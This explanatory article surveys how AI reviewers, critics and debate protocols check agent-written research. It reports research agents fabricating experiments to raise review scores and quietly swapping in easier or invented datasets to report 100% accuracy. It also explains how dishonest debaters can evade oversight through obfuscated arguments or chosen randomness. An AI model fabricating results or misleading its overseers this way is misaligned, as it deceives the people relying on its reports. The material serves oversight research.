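# Review, Critique and Debate Between AI Agents as a Check on Research Findings

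## What is checked, who checks it, and how checkers are scored

Review, critique and debate are ways for AI agents to check research. One agent writes a paper or makes a claim, and other agents grade it, look for faults in it, or argue about it in front of a judge. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, so it can search the literature, run code and write files without a person approving each step. Such checking is needed because agents can now write whole papers, mostly in machine learning, much faster than people can read them.

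*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a paper from The AI Scientist, an early system that goes from idea to manuscript, at roughly $15. It also describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, about one every 2.3 hours. Human checkers already have more papers to handle. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest repository of preprints (papers posted before peer review), received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and names AI tools as one of the causes. The Insider (2026) reports that since October 1 arXiv has accepted at most two submissions per person per calendar month. ICML, a major machine learning conference, involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a survey in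 which 22.5% of the responding reviewers whom ICML had forbidden to use a language model said they had used one anyway. So the human reviews against which automated ones are scored are, in recent years, partly machine-assisted too.

A rate limit caps the volume of papers but doesn't check whether any given paper is right. Kong and colleagues point out that generated code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm, and that fluent text can hide a lack of support for its claims. A finished manuscript is therefore weak evidence that its finding is correct. A finding here is the claim, about the world or about a method, that the study presents its evidence to support.

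### Acceptance, error and truth

"Is this paper any good?" bundles together three questions:

- Would reviewers accept the paper?
- Does the paper contain an error?
- Is the finding true?

Whether a paper is accepted, whether it contains errors and whether its finding is true are separate questions. Reviewers weigh novelty and importance as well as correctness, so they reject many correct papers. A paper with a wrong citation and a mislabelled axis can still report a true finding, and a paper with no detectable mistake can report a false one because the measured effect was luck. The questions also call for different evidence. Conference decisions show which papers were accepted, comparing the text with the code can reveal errors, and establishing whether a finding is true usually takes a new measurement or, in mathematics, a proof.

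A conference's decision to accept or reject a paper can have little to do with whether the paper contains errors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai et al., 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and tries to improve on its method. The researchers submitted early versions of its output to Agents4Science, a conference with AI authors and AI reviewers. The reviewers generally called the work technically sound and praised its comprehensive ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes). The conference still rejected the papers, mainly for small gains, modest novelty, missing comparisons and thin theory. When the human researchers later compared three newer papers from the system with the actual code and results, they found that at least two described auxiliary experiments the system had never run. The versions differ, so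 this doesn't prove that the conference's reviewers missed similar fabrications. But their complaints were almost entirely about whether the work was interesting enough, rather than whether the system had done the work it reported.

### An invented example: from 71% to 74%

Suppose that an agent reports that its new training method raises test accuracy from 71% to 74%. (The example is invented, and so are all its numbers.) Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a model classifies correctly, and the 71% belongs to the baseline, the existing method that the new one is meant to beat. The finding is that the new method works better. Here are four ways in which it could be false:

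1. The agent made up the 74%. No log file contains it.
2. The agent tuned the baseline badly. With a sensible learning rate the old method would reach 74% as well.
3. The agent ran the method with many random seeds and reported the best run. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, and accuracy moves a little from seed to seed.
4. Test examples leaked into the training data, so the model had already seen some of the answers.

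It is easy to underestimate how much choosing the best seed can inflate a result. Suppose the new method makes no difference, and its accuracy averages 71% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that tries 20 seeds and keeps the best one should therefore expect an accuracy of about 73.8% (71 + 1.87 × 1.5), which would reproduce nearly the whole improvement by chance.

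Which of these a checker can catch depends mostly on what the checker has access to. A manuscript-only reader sees only the paper. An artifact-aware reader can compare the paper with its artifacts (the code, data, logs and result files behind it). A fresh test here means a new experiment in which someone outside the agent's control retrains both methods with new seeds and scores them on data the agent never had.

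| What went wrong | Manuscript only | Manuscript and artifacts | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the 74% | Almost never | Yes, if the logs are genuine and complete | Only if the method doesn't in fact help |
| The agent tuned the baseline badly | Sometimes, from stated settings or published scores | Often, from configuration files | Only if the tester tunes the baseline again |
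| The agent reported the best seed | Rarely; silence about the number of runs is a hint | Yes, if the logs include the discarded runs | Yes |
| Test data leaked into training | Rarely | Usually, from the code that splits the data | Yes, because the data are new |

A fresh test is the most direct check on whether a finding is true, but it can miss problems that the other checks would catch. If the agent invented the 74% and the method happens to work, the fresh test will confirm the finding and nobody will notice the fabrication. If the tester copies the agent's weak baseline settings, the three-point gain will reappear even on new data with new seeds.

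Miyai and colleagues observed both the invented number and the false gain in practice. When an automated reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. In that loop, a reviewer that sees only the manuscript prompts the fabrication it fails to detect, then rewards it. In another project, the coding agent normalised the model's scores within each batch of test data. The test code happened to fill each batch with examples from only one of the two classes the model had to tell apart, so the batch statistics carried information about the answer and performance improved for an invalid reason. The researchers say that a human expert would spot this at once, but that doing so takes knowledge of how people in that subfield write test code.

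### The kinds of checker

An automated reviewer is one or more language models prompted or trained to review a paper and give scores or a verdict. The AI Scientist includes one. A simulated review is one in which models imitate peer review and nobody takes a new measurement. It may predict human reviewers' decisions well, but in the example it could at best flag a three-point gain with no error bars as suspicious.

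A critic has the narrower job of finding what is wrong with a particular claim. In cross-critique, agents criticise one another's claims, with or without a judge to settle disputes. Debate has stricter rules, with two agents arguing opposing sides before a judge who knows less than they do. One debater might argue that the 74% is real and the other that it comes from picking seeds. The judge, perhaps a person with only ten minutes, reads only the lines of the log that the debaters quote. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack.

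Reviewers, critics and debaters can each work from the manuscript alone or with the artifacts, but they all reason about evidence that already exists. An external scorer, such as the fresh test above, is a test, measurement or proof checker outside the agents' control that scores the result itself. External scorers are near the top of most rankings of verification signals, but many research questions don't have one.

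Shared error, where several models make or miss the same mistake, limits the benefit of adding more model-based checkers. If three reviewers each miss a given flaw 30% of the time and their misses are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three miss it close to 30% of the time. Real panels fall between these cases. The same concern applies when the reviewer and the author run on the same model.

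### Scoring a checker

Most studies of automated reviewers compare verdicts with some answer key and report a few standard rates. Take 100 invented papers, of which 30 deserve acceptance:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves acceptance | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Deserves rejection | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

- Precision is the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are correct: 24/45 = 53%.
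- Recall is the share of deserving papers that the reviewer accepts: 24/30 = 80%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.533 × 0.80 / (0.533 + 0.80) = 0.64.
- The false positive rate is the share of undeserving papers that the reviewer accepts: 21/70 = 30%.
- The false negative rate is the share of deserving papers that the reviewer rejects: 6/30 = 20%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on deserving papers (80%) and on undeserving ones (49/70 = 70%), so 75%.

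Plain accuracy is 73% here, only three points above the 70% a reviewer would get by rejecting everything. Balanced accuracy gives that reviewer 50%, the same as a coin toss, so it is the better measure when one class is much larger.

F1 has a different weakness. It ignores the 49 correct rejections, and it changes with the share of good papers in the pile even if the reviewer doesn't change. If 50 of the 100 papers are good, a reviewer with the same 80% recall and 30% false positive rate accepts 40 good papers and 15 bad ones, and F1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76. A reviewer who accepts every paper in that pile scores 0.67, which is still higher than the discriminating reviewer's 0.64 on the original pile. Two F1 scores are comparable only if they come from the same papers, or at least from piles with the same share of good papers.

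The mix of good and bad papers also matters to anyone using such a reviewer to filter agent-written papers. If only 10 papers in 100 deserve acceptance, a reviewer with the same error rates accepts 8 good papers and 27 bad ones, so its precision drops to 23%.

These scores mean little unless we know where the answer key came from. If the key labels a paper as deserving acceptance because a conference accepted it, a high score shows that the reviewer can predict conference decisions. Testing whether a reviewer can find errors requires a key that records which papers contain known errors, and testing whether it can tell true findings from false ones requires a key based on measurements of those findings.

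### What the artifacts add, and how often they are available

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a checker gains from seeing a project's logs and code as well as its paper. For each of four flaws, they assembled 100 cases with the flaw and 100 without, using projects from two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. A language model (a Gemini 2.5 Flash preview) then judged whether the flaw was present, from either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code. Here "positive" means "has the flaw", so a false positive is a clean project that the model flags, the reverse of the convention for accepting papers.

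| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half the cases had the flaw, so guessing would score 50%, and the model given only the paper scored about that. The study's design partly explains this result. The researchers planted data leakage by editing code and logs, so the manuscript may have contained no trace of it, in which case no reader could have found it there. The same arguably applies to the 71%-to-74% example. A stronger model than this one, which dates from May 2025, would probably do better with the artifacts, but it still couldn't detect a leak from a manuscript that contains no sign of it.

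The 74% isn't reassuring either. The prompt specified which flaw to look for, whereas an ordinary reviewer has to work that out unaided. Even with that help, the model flagged 30% of the clean projects.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the two systems pick results by test score, which is similar to reporting only the best seed. They gave each system's selection step five candidate runs, ranked by training and validation performance, and then swapped the test scores so that the worst-ranked run had the best one. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-ranked run in none of 200 trials before the swap and in 49% after it. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Readers can't detect this kind of selection from a paper that presents only the chosen run.

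So a lot depends on what research agents release. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, use the term "verification gap" for the distance between what these systems claim and what an outsider can check. They screened 125 candidate works and coded 24 runnable systems for what each makes public:

| Disclosure | Systems (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
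| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run | 9 | 38% |

These rates are approximate because one person did the coding. A second coder, working only from abstracts, checked a sample of ten systems and agreed with the first on released artifacts for nine of them but on selection disclosure for only six. Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the released code still runs, so a reader could probably rerun fewer than 83% of the systems today.

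Code alone is often enough to find a leak between training and test data, and it may reveal a badly tuned baseline. The gap between 83% and 38% matters in the example because code doesn't show whether any run ever produced the 74%, or how many runs the agent threw away. A reader needs the execution trace for that, a log tied to a known seed and an output file, and most of the 24 systems release neither seeds nor traces.

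Ding and colleagues point out that even with a full trace, an agent can run a real experiment, log it accurately, and report a number for an easier task than the one it was set, such as accuracy on a convenient subset of the test data. They propose that somebody other than the agent fix the metric, the data split and the success threshold before the run starts. Luo and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in a test where they randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which should limit a valid method to about 80% or 70% accuracy. In 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 subsampled the supplied data or made up its own dataset, and three of those five runs reported 100% test accuracy. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the change.

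## When debate between agents should expose a false claim, in theory

Someone who can't follow a whole research project may still be able to settle one narrow dispute about it. Debate is designed around that possibility. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way of training AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors to answer. The rules are short:

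1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting a bad argument pass.

The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, which could hold for some questions and judges but not others. Where it holds, an agent that expects a capable opponent does best by telling the truth from the start.

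The theory assumes optimal play, where neither agent could do better by changing its strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped to approach this by training the agents against each other over many debates. Two off-the-shelf models prompted to argue about a paper may play far from optimally, so we can't directly infer from the theorems below how well such a debate would work.

### What the judge can decide

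The main result compares debate with other kinds of help using complexity theory, which sorts questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. The judge in the theory is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Polynomial time is the usual formal standard for a feasible computation.

NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a judge can check in polynomial time. For example, solving a large sudoku may be hard, but checking a completed grid is easy. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, because a program can try every line of play in turn and reuse the same memory. PSPACE contains NP,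 and complexity theorists generally believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this.

A judge with a single adviser who hands over a written proof can decide NP questions. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE. To see where the extra power comes from, take a debate with one statement from each side. The proponent of a claim *q* makes a statement *x*, the critic replies with *y*, and the judge runs a check *H*. The proponent can force a win exactly when

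$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when some statement *x* survives every possible reply. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the front of the formula, and a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE question can be written as a polynomially long chain of this kind. The proof is only a couple of lines long, because it places no limit on the debaters' computing power.

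Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2²⁰, which is about a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test a million. The proponent states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and the critic picks out a wrong one. The proponent then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

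### The 74% in a debate

The same procedure works on the hypothetical finding that a new training method raises test accuracy from 71% to 74%. The proponent supports it with four claims: the 74% comes from a real run, the baseline was properly tuned, nobody picked the best of many seeds, and no test examples leaked into training. Suppose the agent made up the 74%, and the run's log shows 71%.

The critic challenges the first claim, which commits the proponent to 7,400 correct answers on the 10,000 test images. The log contains 7,100. When asked to split the total between two halves of the test set, the proponent claims 3,700 for each. At least one of those figures is too high, and the critic, who has read the log, picks that half. The proponent then splits the figure for that half in the same way, and after at most 14 splits only one image is left. The proponent claims that the model classified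 this image, number 6,212, correctly. The judge checks that line of the log, finds the prediction "cat" next to the true label "dog", and rules for the critic. The judge has to read only one line out of 10,000 and does not need to understand the training method.

Most of this exchange is unnecessary if the proponent writes everything down at the start. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one side lists the result of every step of a computation and the other points to a single step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation built from *s* elementary two-input steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which give the location of the disputed step, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits. The paper also shows that for any problem debate can efficiently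 decide, the judge only needs to read a number of bits that grows logarithmically with the size of the input. These limits cover only what the judge reads, not the work of writing out the steps or finding the faulty one.

### Obfuscated arguments

So far we have assumed that the critic knows where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported trying the protocol on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but could not fix another. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the mistake in it.

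They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, yet nobody knows what those are. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it is prime picks some number *X* and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

One of these statements must be false. To identify it, the honest debater would have to learn something about where the factors lie, and being able to do that repeatedly would amount to factoring the number. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can make the same complaint, that the honest side's argument contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they found no reliable way to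 tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

The judge may struggle to find the flaw because nearly every step of such an argument is correct. If one of 1,000 steps is false and the judge checks 20 at random, the chance of finding the false one is 2%. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right, so length alone isn't a sign of cheating.

This can easily happen in research code, even when nobody intends to deceive. The batch-normalisation leak described earlier came from two choices that could each look harmless alone. A critic can be fairly sure that a result is too good to be true but be unable to find such a cause in several thousand lines of code.

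Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a false conclusion, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would hold unless many of its steps were wrong. This reduces the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random numbers. Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove step by step to a layperson. An experienced researcher might look at a baseline's training curve and know that the learning rate is wrong, mainly from having seen hundreds of such curves.

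### Writing out the whole argument

One reply to the problem of obfuscated arguments is to require the proponent to write out every step. The critic then names one step as faulty, and the judge checks that one. Obfuscation fails because an honest critic can go through all the steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates of this kind in which an honest debater limited to polynomial time can still win against an opponent with unlimited time.

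This requires a complete argument that a person could verify given enough patience, and debaters who can produce it and predict how people will judge each step. That is demanding because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short for an AI system can have a human-checkable version far too long to write down.

The 2023 paper has a version of debate that uses probabilities for judgements on which people disagree. Its example is a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The proponent leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would see a clear methodological flaw in it. If the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the proponent wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

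The number of human judgements in this version depends on *K*, the paper's measure of how sensitive the overall result is to small changes in the raters' probabilities, but doesn't otherwise grow with the length of the argument. With *K* = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would still need roughly 20 million samples of human opinion on the one disputed step. The theorem is about how this number scales, and a practical version would have to accept a much looser tolerance.

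### Estimating where the errors are

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover still breaks a claim into sub-claims, but the critic no longer has to find the false one. Instead, the estimator gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a sub-claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

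Suppose one of the prover's ten statements is false, and the prover doesn't know which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever statement the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gets very little reward. An obfuscated argument is no longer enough to get a large reward, because the prover must also find a specific statement whose estimate is far off.

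An honest prover wins only if it can answer every sub-claim it puts forward and its argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong. The estimator doesn't need stability to beat a false argument. Debate will therefore reject true findings that rest on fragile arguments. This is safer than accepting false findings, but it could still mean rejecting a lot of good research.

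The guarantee holds on average over a set of questions, not for every question. The estimator's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per step, so for ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion. These proofs are also easy to get wrong. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the paper's six authors.

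### How fragile an argument can be

In October 2026 the same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI agent that has written a social science paper. The proponent splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the critic then shows that the argument is too fragile, the proponent loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. The critic doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false.

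One claim is true if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it. Another rests on an argument in which all 99 steps have to be correct. The table shows how likely checking one study or step at random is to expose each claim if it is false.

| What the proponent says | Fewest lies needed if the claim is false | Chance that one random pick finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 17 | 17/66, about 26% |
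| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 | 1/50, or 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 1/99, about 1% |

The number *ρ* is the inverse of the last column, so it is about 4 in the first row and 99 in the third. If the debate goes *d* levels deep, one run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With three levels and *ρ* = 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would expose the false claim with 95% probability. Checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million. With *ρ* = 99, the chance per run is 1 in 99³, so the protocol saves no human judgements compared with checking everything.

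In this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Checking a fragile argument therefore unavoidably takes a lot of work, at least when the critic can't find the flaw directly.

If the argument is robust, a second debater may not be needed. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally capable models, at least one of which is truthful. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that one untrusted prover, questioned with random challenges, can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true PSPACE statement. (The comparison with NP above applies to an adviser who hands over a proof and then answers no questions.) That result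 fails when part of the check is a black box, such as a human opinion or a database. Chen and colleagues recover a version of it for computations whose result doesn't change when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers. If at least 5% of them would have to be false to change the result, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false one.

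Their protocol assumes a computation fixed in advance, while Li and colleagues let the proponent build the argument during the debate, so neither replaces the other. Together, the two results suggest that debate is most useful when an argument is fragile and a capable opponent can find its flaw, which is also when the critic's job is hardest. For a robust argument, a random audit may do nearly as well.

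Many machine learning findings are fragile in this sense. The gain from 71% to 74% depends on the reported number being real, the baseline fair, the seeds unselected and the data clean, and a failure in any one of these can invalidate it. Four conditions are few enough to check individually, but "clean data" may itself depend on several hundred lines of code all being right, which is harder to check. A claim of a gain on most of 30 datasets would be more robust, provided that the same bug doesn't affect all 30.

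### Facts that no argument contains

In all of these protocols, the debate ends with a question that the judge can get answered correctly by a source the theory calls an oracle. Without an oracle, better arguments don't help. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

A judge can settle some disputes about research by checking a log file. But suppose the critic says that the baseline would also reach 74% with a better learning rate. The two agents can agree about every line of code and every entry in the log and still not know whether the critic is right, because nobody has run that experiment. They can argue about which answer is more plausible, and the judge can guess, but somebody has to train the baseline again to settle the question.

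The theory leaves room for an experiment to settle a debate. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle include search results and sensor readings as well as human opinions, and it could also include the result of a training run. Debate would then help choose the experiment, since a tester could run the one comparison the disagreement depends on instead of repeating the whole project. But the new evidence would come from the run, so the debate would be relying on an external scorer.

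A log can also be false. If the agent that invented the 74% also wrote a matching log, the judge will look up image 6,212 and find "dog", as the proponent said. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to reveal parts of a document only if the revealed parts can't be lies, so in practice someone other than the agent under review has to record the logs. Similarly, in the caffeine example, a debate can establish that the proponent followed the review plan as human raters would have. But if the trials that found no effect were never published, both sides can argue honestly from the published ones and reach the wrong answer about caffeine.

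Randomness causes a further problem, much like reporting only the best seed. Irving and colleagues point out that in a simulation with noise, a dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely unlikely. A critic who examines the steps individually will find nothing wrong. The 2023 protocol deals with this by having both sides contribute to every random number, so that neither controls it. Research agents could do the same by running experiments with seeds that the critic helps to choose. Once an experiment has finished, a critic can only look for traces of discarded runs.

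### When the checkers share a blind spot

The theorems also assume that the judge's answers are right, or wrong only in limited ways. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when the judge makes mistakes on some set of questions. This gap is serious if the judge is a language model with the same weaknesses as the debaters.

The debaters may also share weaknesses. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network weights for both so that neither is stronger, but the critic is then likely to overlook the same mistakes as the proponent. When both miss a mistake, the proponent isn't lying and the judge has no dispute to settle. The random picks in Li and colleagues' protocol partly avoid this because the critic doesn't need to see the flaw, but the judge still has to recognise it when the debate reaches it.

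The effect on a panel of reviewers is easy to calculate. Take again the three reviewers with a 30% miss rate, who all miss a flaw 2.7% of the time if they are independent. Now suppose that in half of all cases the three succeed or fail together, and in the other half they are independent. The chance that all three miss the flaw is

$$0.5\times 0.3+0.5\times 0.3^3=0.15+0.0135=16.35\%,$$

or about six times as high. Each reviewer is exactly as good as before. More reviewers barely help:

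| Reviewers | All miss the flaw, independent | All miss the flaw, together in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 15.0% |

The last column cannot fall below 15%, the part of the miss rate that the reviewers share. The arithmetic assumes that half of the miss rate is shared, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between any two reviewers' misses. Only experiments can show how much real models' errors overlap.

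Shared error also makes a unanimous pass weaker evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose half of all papers have the flaw and reviewers never raise a false alarm. If the reviewers' errors are independent, three passes lower the probability that a paper is flawed from 50% to 2.6%. With the shared errors above, three passes lower it only to 14%.

Adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind to those three lowers the chance that they all miss the flaw from 16.4% to 15.4%. Adding a checker that also misses 30% of flaws, but independently of the other three, lowers it to 4.9%.

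## Experiments in which models debate or criticise each other

A debate experiment needs a judge who knows less than the debaters, and the easiest way to arrange this is to hide information from the judge. Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the first attempts used human debaters and didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues got good results with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

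### Debates about a hidden story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported a clear gain with models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They took QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (5,000 words) and kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. For each turn, the system drafted 16 arguments and kept the one rated most persuasive by another model that hadn't seen the story. The judge saw only the exchange, in which a text-matching program marked every quotation as verified or unverified.

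The main comparison was with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge gets | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | At least 89% (estimate) |

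Guessing would score 50%. For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between answering with no information and answering after reading the story. Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is some evidence for the assumption behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where a short quotation can settle the question.

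Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from the quotations. Model judges did best when they saw only quotations, worse when they saw quotations with arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Extra rounds didn't help either, and model judges did best after one or two. So rebuttal, which the theory relies on, contributed little. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations the dishonest debater could invent a different story. In research, the equivalent of a verified quotation would be a line from a log that a program confirms is genuine.

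The debaters also argued far from optimally. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge was wrong, and found that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates the judge got wrong.

### Debates in which nothing is hidden

The gain from debate mostly disappeared when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks, and on nine of them the judge did worse than a single model with a good prompt. A weaker judge, Claude 2, got no benefit from GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On very hard science questions, the debaters often didn't know enough to make a persuasive case.

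Kenton and colleagues tested this more broadly, with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. Five were "closed" tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and one task used images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and four different models judged. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but they call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. A more demanding baseline is the judge answering alone:

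| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

On the hidden-article tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than with neither a debate nor the article. Every judge, including Gemma, did better still when it read the article. A reviewer who can read the code and logs should therefore probably do so, and debate is more useful when the material is too long or too specialised for the reviewer.

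Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 logic-task debates in which their strongest judge had ruled wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. Finding an error doesn't help if the judge can't follow the explanation, and the theorems on debate mostly assume that the judge can.

An agent that writes a paper normally argues for what it believes is true, so assigning sides at random is unrealistic. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the model defended the answer it would have given anyway. On closed tasks, that answer was right 84% of the time. When a single consultant argued for an answer, judges tended to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

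That trade is more worthwhile when more of the author's claims are wrong. As an invented example, suppose a judge working without a critic accepts 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones, and a critic lowers these rates to 90% and 50%. If 84% of claims are true, the critic raises overall accuracy only from 83.0% to 83.6%, although the share of accepted claims that are false falls from 14% to 10%. If only half of the claims are true, accuracy rises from 57.5% to 70%.

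All of these debaters are now more than two years old. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) still cites Michael, Khan and Kenton and their colleagues for the comparison between debate and consultancy, and notes that consultancy is close to how people use AI in practice, since someone usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. It's hard to say in which direction stronger models would change the results. A current model would probably make fewer elementary logical errors as a judge and so waste fewer good criticisms. But it would also answer more questions correctly without a debate, which leaves less for a debate to add. Khan and colleagues recommended repeating the weak-judge test with the next generation of models, especially on hard science questions.

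### A trained critic for code

A critic can also work without an opponent, by writing a list of problems for a person to read. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model at OpenAI to do this for short Python programs. People rating a critic's output may not know about the bugs it missed, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those ratings to train the model, called CriticGPT.

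CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues still think some people could outperform the model. For errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

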